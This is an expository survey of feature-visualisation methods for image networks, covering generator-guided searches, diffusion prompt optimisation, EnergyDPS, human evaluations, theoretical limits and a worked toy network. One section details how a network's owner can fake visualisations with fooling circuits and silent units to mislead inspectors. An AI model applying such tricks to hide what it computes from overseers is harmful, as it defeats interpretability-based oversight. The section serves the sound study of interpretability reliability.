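XDream's search algorithm contains no assumptions about what images look like, so any realism in the pictures comes from the generator. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) describes this generator as more expressive than an ordinary GAN. Codes unlike those in its training data can produce arbitrary combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures that do not resemble any object. This flexibility weakens the generator's bias towards complete, familiar things, but we cannot tell from it how much of a given picture came from the generator.

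Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested this directly by using the same neurons to guide two generators at once. One was Dosovitskiy and Brox's, which Wang and Ponce call DeePSim. The other was BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet that produces photorealistic images of objects. DeePSim reproduced random photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

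They recorded from two macaques in three areas: V1, the first stage of the visual cortex; V4, an intermediate stage; and PIT, the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later stage. The table shows how many searches raised the firing rate significantly.

| Area | DeePSim | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN failed in V1 even though its first images excited the neurons more than DeePSim's did. A researcher using only BigGAN might have concluded that such a search could not find any preference in these neurons.

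In PIT, the two searches often ended with very different pictures that evoked similar firing rates. At one recording site, the DeePSim search produced a brown curved surface, while the BigGAN search produced a bird-like creature on grass. The curve of the creature's neck resembled the curved edge in the DeePSim picture. Someone who saw only the BigGAN picture could easily have concluded that the site was selective for birds.

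Wang and Ponce looked for such shared parts by using a statistical model to map which regions of the pictures best predicted the responses. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and practically zero when they came from different sites. Pictures from the same site were also slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for different sites. These differences are statistically clear but small. Most of what one sees in the pictures therefore depends on the generator, and the part they share is the better guide to what the neuron responds to.

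For CNN units, the pictures from the two generators were also more alike when they were made for the same unit. But DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer, including the object-class layer. Restricting the search to realistic objects thus excluded the images that activated the units most.

A single score per image also hides how the response changes over time. PIT sites responded more strongly to DeePSim's pictures from 50 to 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and to BigGAN's from 110 milliseconds onwards. Because the search used the average from 50 to 200 milliseconds, the two sets of pictures looked equally effective.

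In further experiments, Wang and Ponce checked whether the search had reached a peak. They changed the final BigGAN code step by step along one direction at a time and measured the response. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve, mostly with its peak near the image the search had found, and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After weaker searches, 25% gave a bell-shaped curve and 36% a steady rise or fall. A response that keeps rising in some direction is a sign that the search stopped too early, and the same check would work for any method that searches a code.

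### Optimising a text prompt

Text-to-image diffusion models can draw a far wider range of pictures than the generators of 2016. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which steer the removal of the starting noise z. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, keep such a model fixed and search for the prompt. For a hidden unit with activation a, the search looks for

t* = arg max E_z[a(G(z, t))]

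where G(z, t) is the image that the model draws from noise z and prompt t, and E_z is the average over different starting noise.

The simplest prompt has a single adjustable vector in place of a word. This *soft prompt* does not have to match any real word. At each optimisation step, the method generates an image, runs the network under study on it, and sends the derivative back through the diffusion model and the text encoder to the vector. Doing this through hundreds of denoising steps would take too much computation, so Pennisi and colleagues use a faster diffusion model that needs fewer than ten. They also choose new noise at every optimisation step, because a prompt optimised for one fixed noise sample z would not work with others.

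The user can add ordinary words to the soft prompt. If the prompt starts with "A texture of" or "A shape of", the search shows which textures or shapes excite a class unit. DGN-AM does not allow such specific searches.

#### Pictures without the object

Pennisi and colleagues compared their method, DiffExplainer, with DGN-AM on CaffeNet. For "bee", DGN-AM produced images of bees, while DiffExplainer produced flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled, and for "flagpole" it produced the flag of the United States. They argue that DGN-AM hides these biases because its generator can only produce images like those it was trained on.

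The pictures of flowers may be better evidence of what the "bee" unit responds to than the pictures of bees. If a picture without a bee excites the unit as strongly as pictures with one, the unit can respond that strongly without a bee. A picture that includes a bee doesn't show whether the unit would have responded to the flower alone. This argument depends on how strongly the picture activates the unit, not on how good it looks. A search that got stuck might also end at flowers, and Pennisi and colleagues report that theirs sometimes settles on unclear images, depending on the starting point.

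Their explanation of the difference is too strong. A diffusion model also learns from a limited, though much larger, collection of images, and the older generator could draw scenes, such as jail cells, that were not among its training classes. It may also be easier to reach flowers than bees with a prompt because of the text encoder, not CaffeNet.

A more convincing test used a bias that the researchers had created themselves. They trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces in which each age group came from a single ethnic group. DiffExplainer's pictures for each age showed the corresponding ethnicity. The researchers judged this by eye, but here they knew what bias the training data contained.

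They also automated the search for biases. For each class, they took the five most important units in the last hidden layer, generated ten pictures per unit, and used another network to measure how much of each picture the named object covered. If the object covered too little, they counted the unit as responding to a *spurious* feature, one that accompanies the object but isn't part of it. They compared their results with Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people had labelled such units as spurious or core. For animals, agreement was above 80% in classes where the five labels were all spurious or all core, but only about 50% in mixed classes. Pennisi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the human labels, but agreement is also easiest to reach when all five units have the same label.

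### Prompts made of real words

People cannot read a soft prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the search to actual words. The language model BERT fills in the gaps in a sentence, and the search adjusts only a set of vectors placed in front of the sentence, which influence BERT's output. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion turns the completed sentence into a picture, and the classifier's response to the picture guides the next change to the vectors.

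Choosing a word is normally a yes-or-no decision without a useful derivative, so DEXTER uses a standard approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, to make the choice differentiable. The signal reaching the adjustable vectors was still very weak, because it had to pass through the classifier, the diffusion model and the text encoder. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a shortcut. The method records which word has given the best average response so far in each gap, and also trains the vectors to make BERT predict it.

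#### Comparison with the class name

The prompts were tested by generating 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes. The table gives the average score for activating the class, out of 100. Half of the classes were chosen because their important units respond to spurious features, and the other half because these units respond to the object itself.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | All |
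|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

For classes with core features, the class name alone works almost as well as DEXTER. A picture of a marmot that excites the "marmot" unit is therefore weak evidence of what the classifier has learned, since Stable Diffusion can draw a marmot without the classifier. The optimised words add most where the classifier relies on something other than the object. The scores vary widely between classes, with standard deviations of 15 to 31 even for DEXTER.

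Without the shortcut, the average score for prompts with several words fell from 75.4 to 11.8. The low score in the DiffExplainer row does not show how well soft prompts work, because that comparison used captions and so lost anything in the soft prompt that words did not express.

In one study, 100 participants compared pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heatmaps of the regions that a classifier relied on. They more often chose DEXTER's pictures as similar in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's as similar in shape, texture or colour. This fits the difference between the two searches, since a word such as "snow" names a thing but hardly determines its texture.

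#### From words to biases

Carnemolla and colleagues also used the words to improve classifiers. One of their datasets, CelebA, contains few blond men, so an ordinary hair-colour classifier was right for only 47.7% of its worst group. They collected the words that excited each class, used CLIP to find photographs that matched them, and retrained the classifier to do well on these groups too. Its accuracy on the worst group rose to 91.3%, slightly above the 90.4% of the best competing method. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, DEXTER reached 90.5%, against 92.4% for the best competitor. The method needs photographs for the matching and retraining, though not for the word search.

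DEXTER can also produce a written report by generating 50 images for a class and using a language model to describe each one and summarise any biases. Participants rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but they had been told beforehand what biases the training data contained. The reports also closely resembled ones written from the real training photographs, with a similarity of 0.90. Two reports about faces in the same format would be quite similar anyway, so this figure needs to be compared with the similarity to reports about a different classifier.

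Carnemolla and colleagues also checked more directly whether the language model was inventing biases, by adding the most prominent visual feature from each report to the image prompt. The class activation rose, which supports the claim that the feature matters to the classifier. However, the added word can also change the rest of the picture, so the test does not isolate that feature.

Each prompt takes about ten minutes to optimise. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) requires no training. It uses an image-and-text model to build a hierarchical vocabulary for a subject such as faces or architecture, then explains the classifier in its terms. The vocabulary makes the explanations easy to read but limits them to the concepts it contains.

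### Weighting photographs by activation

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that prompts lose information. A text-to-image model produces one distribution of pictures for each prompt, and the distribution that best represents a unit may not correspond to any prompt. They expect this to matter most inside a network, where many features are hard to put into words.

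The objection applies fully to DEXTER, which uses real words. It is weaker for DiffExplainer because its soft prompts need not correspond to words, but one vector still cannot specify every kind of picture.

#### The distribution and how to sample from it

Their alternative, EnergyDPS, has no prompt to optimise. It starts from the distribution p of natural images and looks for a new distribution q that has a required average activation m but otherwise stays as close to p as possible. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)). Setting the derivative of the corresponding constrained problem to zero gives log(q/p) = βs + constant, and therefore

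q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where s(x) is the activation for image x, and β grows with the required average.

Suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 2 and 1% give 5. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9, 0.09 × e² ≈ 0.67 and 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48, so the three groups make up about 30%, 22% and 49% of the new distribution. With β = 2, the last group makes up 97%. Activation maximisation would show only that group at any setting, or might even produce an unnatural image with an activation of 8 instead.

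The formula is close to the one in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, and identical to it if s(x) is the logarithm of the class probability and β is 1. EnergyDPS thus returns to separating the prior from the condition, but uses a diffusion model as a much better prior. At every denoising step, it estimates what the finished image will look like, runs the network under study on this estimate, and shifts the noisy image in the direction that raises the activation.

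#### Comparison on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent image model trained without labels. Because a unit often responds to several unrelated things, they trained an additional network to describe one layer's activations as a combination of a few *features*, and visualised those instead of the units. For 100 random features, they tuned each method to reach a similar activation, then asked four people and two AI models to describe what each set of four pictures had in common and to rate its clarity from 1 to 4. The raters did not know which method had made the pictures. MACO, in the first row of the table, is a recent form of activation maximisation without a trained generator.

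| Method | Activation | Rating by people | Rating by GPT-5.4 | Rating by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS gave the clearest pictures by a wide margin. A realistic prior cannot fully explain this, since DiffExplainer also uses a diffusion model. But the table only partly supports the objection to prompts. DiffExplainer's activation was just 5% lower, and it was higher for one of the two features reported individually. Its prompts could produce images that excite the features, but those images lacked a recognisable common theme.

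The study is small, and the raters judged clarity, not correctness. Their descriptions agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods, but several people can agree that a set of pictures shows wings even if the feature responds to something else that tends to appear near wings. Testing this would require photographs with and without wings.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the sampling with both a feature and a fixed text description, and gradually increased the influence of the text. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the pictures changed to show something quite different, so very different pictures can all produce a high activation. Zhou and colleagues present this as a warning against adding a text or class objective. The warning applies equally to the prior, which also determines what a picture shows wherever the activation does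 not.

EnergyDPS gives the generator a large role by design, keeping its images as close to natural ones as the required activation allows. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the model responds to. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than methods that optimise a single image. However, β makes the generator's contribution easier to examine. Setting β to 0 with the same random noise gives the picture that the diffusion model would have produced without the feature, so comparing the two pictures shows what the feature changed.

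## Tests of synthesised images: whether people can use them and whether they can be faked

EnergyDPS's raters judged only how clear its pictures were. A stricter test is whether people who have studied images that excite a unit can tell which of two new photographs excites it more. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first such test on units inside a CNN rather than on its final output.

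### Choosing between two photographs

Participants predicted which of two photographs would activate a feature map in GoogLeNet more strongly, measured by the average activation of the whole map, and said how confident they were. The two photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, one from each end of the map's range of responses. They appeared between two sets of nine reference images, one set that activates the map strongly and one that activates it least. The reference images were either photographs or images synthesised with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, which uses no trained generator. A control condition had no reference images.

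Ten people who knew about CNNs were tested on 45 feature maps in each condition. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often very confident. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Critics had suspected that published visualisations look convincing because researchers pick the best ones. Participants did not do significantly better on the nine maps, out of 45, that had been picked for being easy to interpret. With so few maps and participants, the test could have missed a small difference.

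A second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise in CNNs, on 80 feature maps. The experts did no better than the others. With the same display of 18 images, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesised images. With a single strongly exciting image, it was 73% for a photograph and about 65% for a synthesised image, so the additional images helped much more when they were photographs.

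One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues fairly reply that such explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. But the test still doesn't require participants to know what causes the activation. Someone who has seen nine dogs can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the map responds to ears, fur or grass. A rough idea of the subject is often enough because the two photographs come from opposite ends of the activation range.

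### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

Olah and colleagues argued that synthesised images separate the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by changing one photograph instead of comparing two.

Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a feature map, each with a plain square covering about a sixth of the image. One square was placed where it reduced the map's activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the map more. For example, someone who knows that a map responds to a dog's eyes but not to the rest of its head should choose the copy with the eyes uncovered.

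The study tested 18 feature maps from nine layers of GoogLeNet. There were five conditions, each with 50 participants recruited online:

- nine synthesised images, made with Olah and colleagues' method
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthesised images
- nine photographs, blurred except for the patch that excited the map most
- no reference images.

Accuracy was 67% with synthesised images, between 66% and 67% in the other three conditions with reference images, and 60% without reference images. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, took the test too and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. Simple rules that ignored the reference images did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area.

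The synthesised images therefore helped a little, but showed no sign of the advantage over photographs expected from Olah and colleagues' argument. It is less clear that all four kinds of reference are equally informative, because the task may be too hard to reveal differences between methods. Even the blurred photographs, which pointed directly to the important patch in nine other images, did not raise accuracy. Some squares changed the activation much more than others, and accuracy tended to be higher where the two copies differed more. Results also varied greatly between maps, with one clearly below chance. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size cannot precisely cover whatever excites a unit.

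The two studies also share most of their researchers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. It did repeat the earlier comparison online, with some of the same feature maps, and again found photographs more helpful.

### How far the results carry over

Neither study tested DGN-AM or any other method with a trained generator, so we can only infer how people would do with such images. Borowski and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for other visualisation methods. A generator's images look more like photographs, so people might find them easier to match to new photographs. But DGN-AM's images for a given unit vary little, and much of the benefit of photographs came from seeing several. DGN-AM also produced worse images for GoogLeNet, the network in both studies, than for CaffeNet. In the covering task, a generator that adds grass beneath every lawn mower could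 lead people to keep the wrong patch visible.

People judged the pictures from EnergyDPS, DEXTER, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions without having to predict an activation, so those results cannot be compared with the 82% and 92%.

The result for photographs supports showing people several photographs that excite a feature map, as Zeiler and Fergus do in their top-nine displays. Those displays also include projections, but participants saw only photographs, so the result does not show whether the projections add anything.

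### Newer images without a trained generator

Researchers have also continued to improve activation maximisation without a trained generator. *MACO* (magnitude constrained optimisation, 2023) treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its crests fall). According to Zhu and Cangelosi's *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and searches only over the phases. Fine patterns are weak in natural images, so this should prevent fine-grained noise from dominating. Like Olah and colleagues' prior, the constraint contains no information about which objects occur together.

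The pictures may still be hard to read. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, people found them much less clear than EnergyDPS's.

Zhou and colleagues place MACO and VITAL, a method from 2025, in the same family as Olah and colleagues' method. They object that all these methods search for an extreme image, which may be unlike typical ones. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. They add that the penalties used to make such images look natural introduce artefacts.

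They also criticise selecting only photographs above a fixed activation threshold. Suppose 9% of photographs give a unit an activation of 2, 1% give it 5, and the rest give 0. With a threshold of 1.9, nine out of ten selected photographs have an activation of 2. With a threshold of 2.1, none of them do, and the unit may seem to respond to something else. EnergyDPS avoids this jump by giving stronger activations more weight instead of discarding everything below a threshold. In a two-dimensional simulation where both methods produced the same average activation, weighting also kept the distribution closer to the original than thresholding did. This is a reason to show photographs from several activation levels, though a simulation can't show how often the problem misleads people.

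#### Vision transformers

Zhu and Cangelosi applied activation maximisation to three CNNs and to ViT-B/16, a transformer with about 86 million weights. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. To get something comparable to a feature map, they took the number at the same position in every token and combined these numbers into one value. They then searched over 1,000 steps for an image that raised this value, randomly shifting, scaling or rotating the image along the way.

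All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat the object, while the transformer's pictures were more diffuse. Pictures from the transformer's first two layers showed fine dots and stripes, and by the fifth layer they were more complex.

The researchers attribute the diffuse pictures to the way a transformer relates distant parts of an image, but the method may just work less well on this network. They interpret the pictures by eye, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

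Their account of why the pictures look natural is also doubtful. They search over wave components instead of pixels and say this inherently suppresses fine-grained noise, but their published algorithm treats all frequencies alike. The transform between pixels and waves is linear and preserves distances up to a constant factor, so plain gradient steps on either one change the image in the same way, apart from step size. Any improvement probably comes from the random transformations or from a weighting of the frequencies that the published algorithm omits, like the one Olah and colleagues used.

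### Giving a unit a false picture

The studies with human participants used networks that nobody had tampered with. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone who controls a network can make a unit's synthesised image show almost anything without noticeably changing how the network classifies photographs.

Their *fooling circuit* exploits the fact that activation maximisation usually starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Suppose the unit F responds to feathers and the unit D to doughnuts. The circuit adds a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and three further units:

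B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a constant larger than any activation of D or F. Unit A then takes the place of F in the network.

When k = 100, a photograph with D = 2 and F = 30 has E = 1, so B is 0, C is 30 and A is 30, the same as F. A synthesised image with the same D and F has E = 0, so B is 2, C is 0 and A is 2, the same as D. For the synthesised image, the ReLU in C also blocks the derivative from F. A search for an image that excites A therefore follows the derivative of D and produces an image of a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph.

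Geirhos and colleagues trained E on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of the search. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. They then added a circuit for every class unit of GoogLeNet, so that each unit showed the picture of a different class. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally mistook a photograph for a synthesised image.

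The researchers also made a false picture that did not come from an existing unit. They replaced D with a single filter the size of the image, whose weights were the pixel values of the *Mona Lisa*. The input that most excites a weighted sum is a scaled copy of its weights, so the search produced a distorted *Mona Lisa*.

#### Silent units

A second method of faking the images needs no classifier. It works because synthesised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added *silent units* to a layer of ResNet-50, with biases so negative that their activation was zero for every training photograph. As an image is synthesised, activation rises above the range that photographs produce, the silent units become active, and their filters determine the picture.

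All 512 feature maps in the layer then gave nearly identical pictures, but the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked when the search started from a photograph instead of noise.

These manipulations matter most if an outside inspector relies on visualisation to check a network, for example when a company wants to hide what its model responds to. They are not evidence that such deception happens in practice. The fooling circuit leaves traces, since visualising D and F still produces their original pictures. Geirhos and colleagues expect that people could easily learn to detect any particular trick, but that others would invent new ones.

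### Whether a generator would prevent the deception

Geirhos and colleagues did not try to fool a search that uses a trained generator, so what follows is inference from how the methods work.

The proof that the fooling circuit works assumes that photographs and the images produced during the search do not overlap. A generator that draws realistic images from the start makes this assumption less plausible. If E classified the generated images as photographs, the search would follow F and correctly show feathers.

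Even if a synthesised image looks like a photograph to a person, a classifier may detect small regularities that the generator leaves in it. Someone who knew which generator an inspector would use could train E on its output. Existing detectors may also cope with some changes of method, since E recognised the synthesised images just as well when Geirhos and colleagues switched off the random transformations in the search. The generator would therefore offer the most protection if the person who altered the network did not know about it.

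A generator would probably offer less protection against silent units, which depend on the strength of the activation and not on realism. Generated images can also produce stronger activations than photographs, as Xiao and Kreiman's evolved images did, so they could switch the silent units on. A method such as EnergyDPS, which can aim for a moderate activation, might avoid this. Geirhos and colleagues similarly suggest that a search could stop below a chosen activation threshold, though they expect that silent units could be adapted to this.

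A generator could even make tampering harder to notice. If a search without a generator produces the *Mona Lisa* for a class unit, the inspector knows that something is wrong. A generator that cannot reproduce the painting might instead produce a portrait or another ordinary scene, which would not look suspicious.

The original fooling circuit should not affect methods that start from a photograph, because E outputs 1 for a photograph and A then behaves like F. A saliency map, a deconvnet projection or a display of the photographs that excite A most would reflect A's response to feathers. But people can manipulate these displays too. Geirhos and colleagues warn that even showing photographs and synthesised images together may not be reliable, citing a 2024 study by Nanfack and colleagues that changed which photographs excited a unit most while leaving its synthesised picture intact.

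### A check on ordinary networks

A synthesised picture may also be misleading when nobody has altered the network. If the picture for the "cat" unit shows what the network uses to recognise cats, then it and photographs of cats should excite similar units in the earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an ordinary GoogLeNet.

They made ten pictures for each of ten classes with Olah and colleagues' method. At each layer, they used a rank correlation to compare the activations for these pictures with those for photographs of the same class. They then scaled the result so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the typical similarity between photographs of different classes.

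Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, meaning that a synthesised picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Through most of the network, two photographs from other datasets, including a dataset with no ImageNet classes, were still more similar to each other than the synthesised pictures were to photographs of their class. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the difference.

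Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result shows that synthesised images reach a high class score through different activations from those natural images produce, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The correlation compares activations position by position. If a synthesised image contains six cats' heads and a photograph has one in the middle, many activations will differ even if the same filters respond to the heads. Comparing the average activation of each feature map would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

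A realistic picture can also pass the check but mislead. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass because it would excite much the same units as the photographs, even though the unit does not respond to the cow. The risk is greater with generators because they add familiar surroundings.

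### What the extremes of a function determine

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether a better search could make such pictures reliable in general. They treat a unit as a function f that gives every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation shows which images have the highest and lowest activations and gives both values. They then ask whether this is enough to predict f(x) for every other image x.

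Someone who knows only a function's two extreme values can guess halfway between them and be wrong by at most half the range. According to the main theorem, for most kinds of function, no method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error.

Two functions of a single number show why. Suppose f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, while f₂ rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there. A search can return x = 0 as the lowest point and x = 1 as the highest for both functions. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction for this point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

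The table shows what one can conclude with certainty from a visualisation if one knows more about the unit. An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant.

| What one knows about the unit | Can one predict its activation? | Can one tell whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest value? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| It is affine in separate pieces | No | No |
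| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

The second row covers networks built from convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, because these operations are piecewise affine. Neither a generator nor a hand-written penalty changes the result, since both affect only which extreme images the search finds. The researchers expect that similar proofs would cover displaying the photographs with the highest activations.

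The theorem covers the worst case. For every unit one interprets correctly, another possible unit has the same visualisation but behaves differently. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such a unit. The theorem also requires a guarantee for all possible images, while people usually want to know about photographs.

The 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment is therefore compatible with the theorem. Participants had to distinguish two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range, and they interpreted the synthesised images well enough to do this for many of the units in GoogLeNet. The theorem implies that they could not tell from the synthesised images alone which units they were misreading.

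It also suggests that units whose responses are closer to affine should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet, using results from a later experiment with human participants. They started a search from photographs that already excited each unit and measured how much the direction of the derivative changed between steps. Units with smaller changes at the beginning of the search tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). But a second measure, how far the search's path strayed from a straight line, had practically no correlation with interpretability (0.02), and the researchers describe the evidence as very preliminary.

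## Every method applied to one three-pixel network

We can fully describe a network with three pixels and three hidden units in two lines, then check where each method agrees with that description. Nobody has such a description for a unit in GoogLeNet. We start with the formula shared by inversion and activation maximisation, which are the same calculation with different settings.

### One formula for inversion and activation maximisation

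In their 2016 paper on natural pre-images, Mahendran and Vedaldi search for the image x that minimises

R(x) + C ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀)

Here Φ(x) is the code of x, and R is the natural image prior, which penalises extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. The loss ℓ compares the code with a target Φ₀, and C weights this loss against the prior. For AlexNet, they lowered C from 300 in the early layers to 1 in the deepest.

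For inversion, Φ₀ is the code of a photograph, and ℓ is the same relative squared distance between codes as in their 2014 search.

For activation maximisation, Φ₀ is a list of weights, one for each unit:

ℓ = −⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ / Z

The angle brackets mean that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. If one unit has weight 1 and all others have weight 0, minimising this loss maximises that unit's activation. Z keeps the loss comparable between units with different ranges. It is the unit's highest activation on ImageNet's validation photographs, times the squared width of its receptive field.

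A third setting produces images called *caricatures*. The weights are the positive activations for a photograph, and the search starts from that photograph, so the caricature exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to. For a photograph of a red fox, the caricature from conv5 emphasised the head, and those from the fully connected layers added more fox heads in the background.

DGN-AM is a variant of the same search, with the generated image G(y) in place of x and the penalty on the code y.

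The deconvnet, the gradient and guided backpropagation do not fit the formula because they never compute the code of a new image. They also use information missing from Φ₀, namely which units were active for the photograph and which inputs held the maxima. In their other 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much this information improves reconstruction by giving it to inversion networks along with the code. With both records, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with the positions of the maxima alone, and 46% lower than with the active units alone.

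The two families are still related, because the gradient gives the direction of a single step of activation maximisation. But the search normally starts from noise and computes a new record at every step, so no photograph determines the result.

### The network and its exact behaviour

The example is invented. The network has three hidden units:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

a₃ = max(0, x₂)

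Its output is h = 2a₁ + a₂ − a₃. For the image (2, 1, 2), the hidden code is (1, 0, 1), and h = 2 × 1 + 0 − 1 = 1.

If no pixel is negative, the whole network reduces to two cases:

h = 2x₁ − 3x₂ when x₁ ≥ x₂

h = −x₁ when x₁ < x₂

A high output therefore requires a bright pixel 1 and a dark pixel 2. Pixel 3 has no effect at all.

### Three backward passes

Each method starts with the number 1 at the output. Multiplying by the output weights sends the signals 2, 1 and −1 to the three hidden units. The methods differ in which of these signals they let through:

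| Method | Signal at a₁ | Signal at a₂ | Signal at a₃ | Result for the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | −1 | (2, −3, 0) |
| Deconvnet | 2 | 1 | 0 | (1, −1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, −2, 0) |

The last column multiplies each signal by the weights between that hidden unit and the pixels. For the gradient, this is

2 × (1, −1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, −3, 0)

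and for the deconvnet

2 × (1, −1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 0)

All three methods correctly give pixel 3 the value 0, but only the gradient gives the right size for pixel 2's effect. Raising pixel 2 from 1 to 1.1 lowers h by 0.3. If the other two results are read as rates of change, the deconvnet predicts a drop of 0.1 and guided backpropagation a drop of 0.2. Both leave out a₃, which lowers the output, and the deconvnet also includes a₂, which is inactive for this image.

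The saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* drops the signs, which gives (2, 3, 0), so pixel 2 is the brightest. This correctly shows that a small change to pixel 2 has the largest effect, but a viewer could easily mistake pixel 2 for the reason the output is high.

The deconvnet gives (1, −1, 0) for every image, because this network has no max pooling and so no switches. The gradient and guided backpropagation depend on the image only through which units are active. All images in which pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2 and pixel 2 is above zero activate the same units, so each method gives the same map for all of them.

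For the image (1, 2, 2), a₂ and a₃ are active, and the gradient is (−1, 0, 0). Pixel 2 now has a saliency of zero, although setting it to 0 would raise h from −1 to 2.

Multiplying the gradient by the original image gives (4, −3, 0). These values add up to h = 1, but they don't reliably measure each pixel's share of the output. Setting pixel 1 to 0 lowers h by 1 rather than 4, because a₁ switches off once pixel 1 is no brighter than pixel 2.

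### Inverting the hidden code

Inversion receives the code (1, 0, 1) without the image. Since a₃ = 1, pixel 2 must be 1, and since a₁ = 1, pixel 1 must be 2. The code does not constrain pixel 3, so every image (2, 1, x₃) produces this code.

A search with a small penalty on pixel values minimises

½[(a₁ − 1)² + a₂² + (a₃ − 1)²] + λ(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)

With λ = 0.01, the best image is about (1.90, 0.94, 0), and with λ = 0.001 it is about (1.99, 0.99, 0). The penalty hardly changes the two pixels that the code determines, but it turns pixel 3 completely black, however small λ is.

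Without the penalty, pixel 3 would keep its random starting value. Several searches would then produce images that differ only in pixel 3, which is how Mahendran and Vedaldi look for invariances. With the penalty, every successful search makes pixel 3 black, and one could wrongly conclude that it must be black to produce the code.

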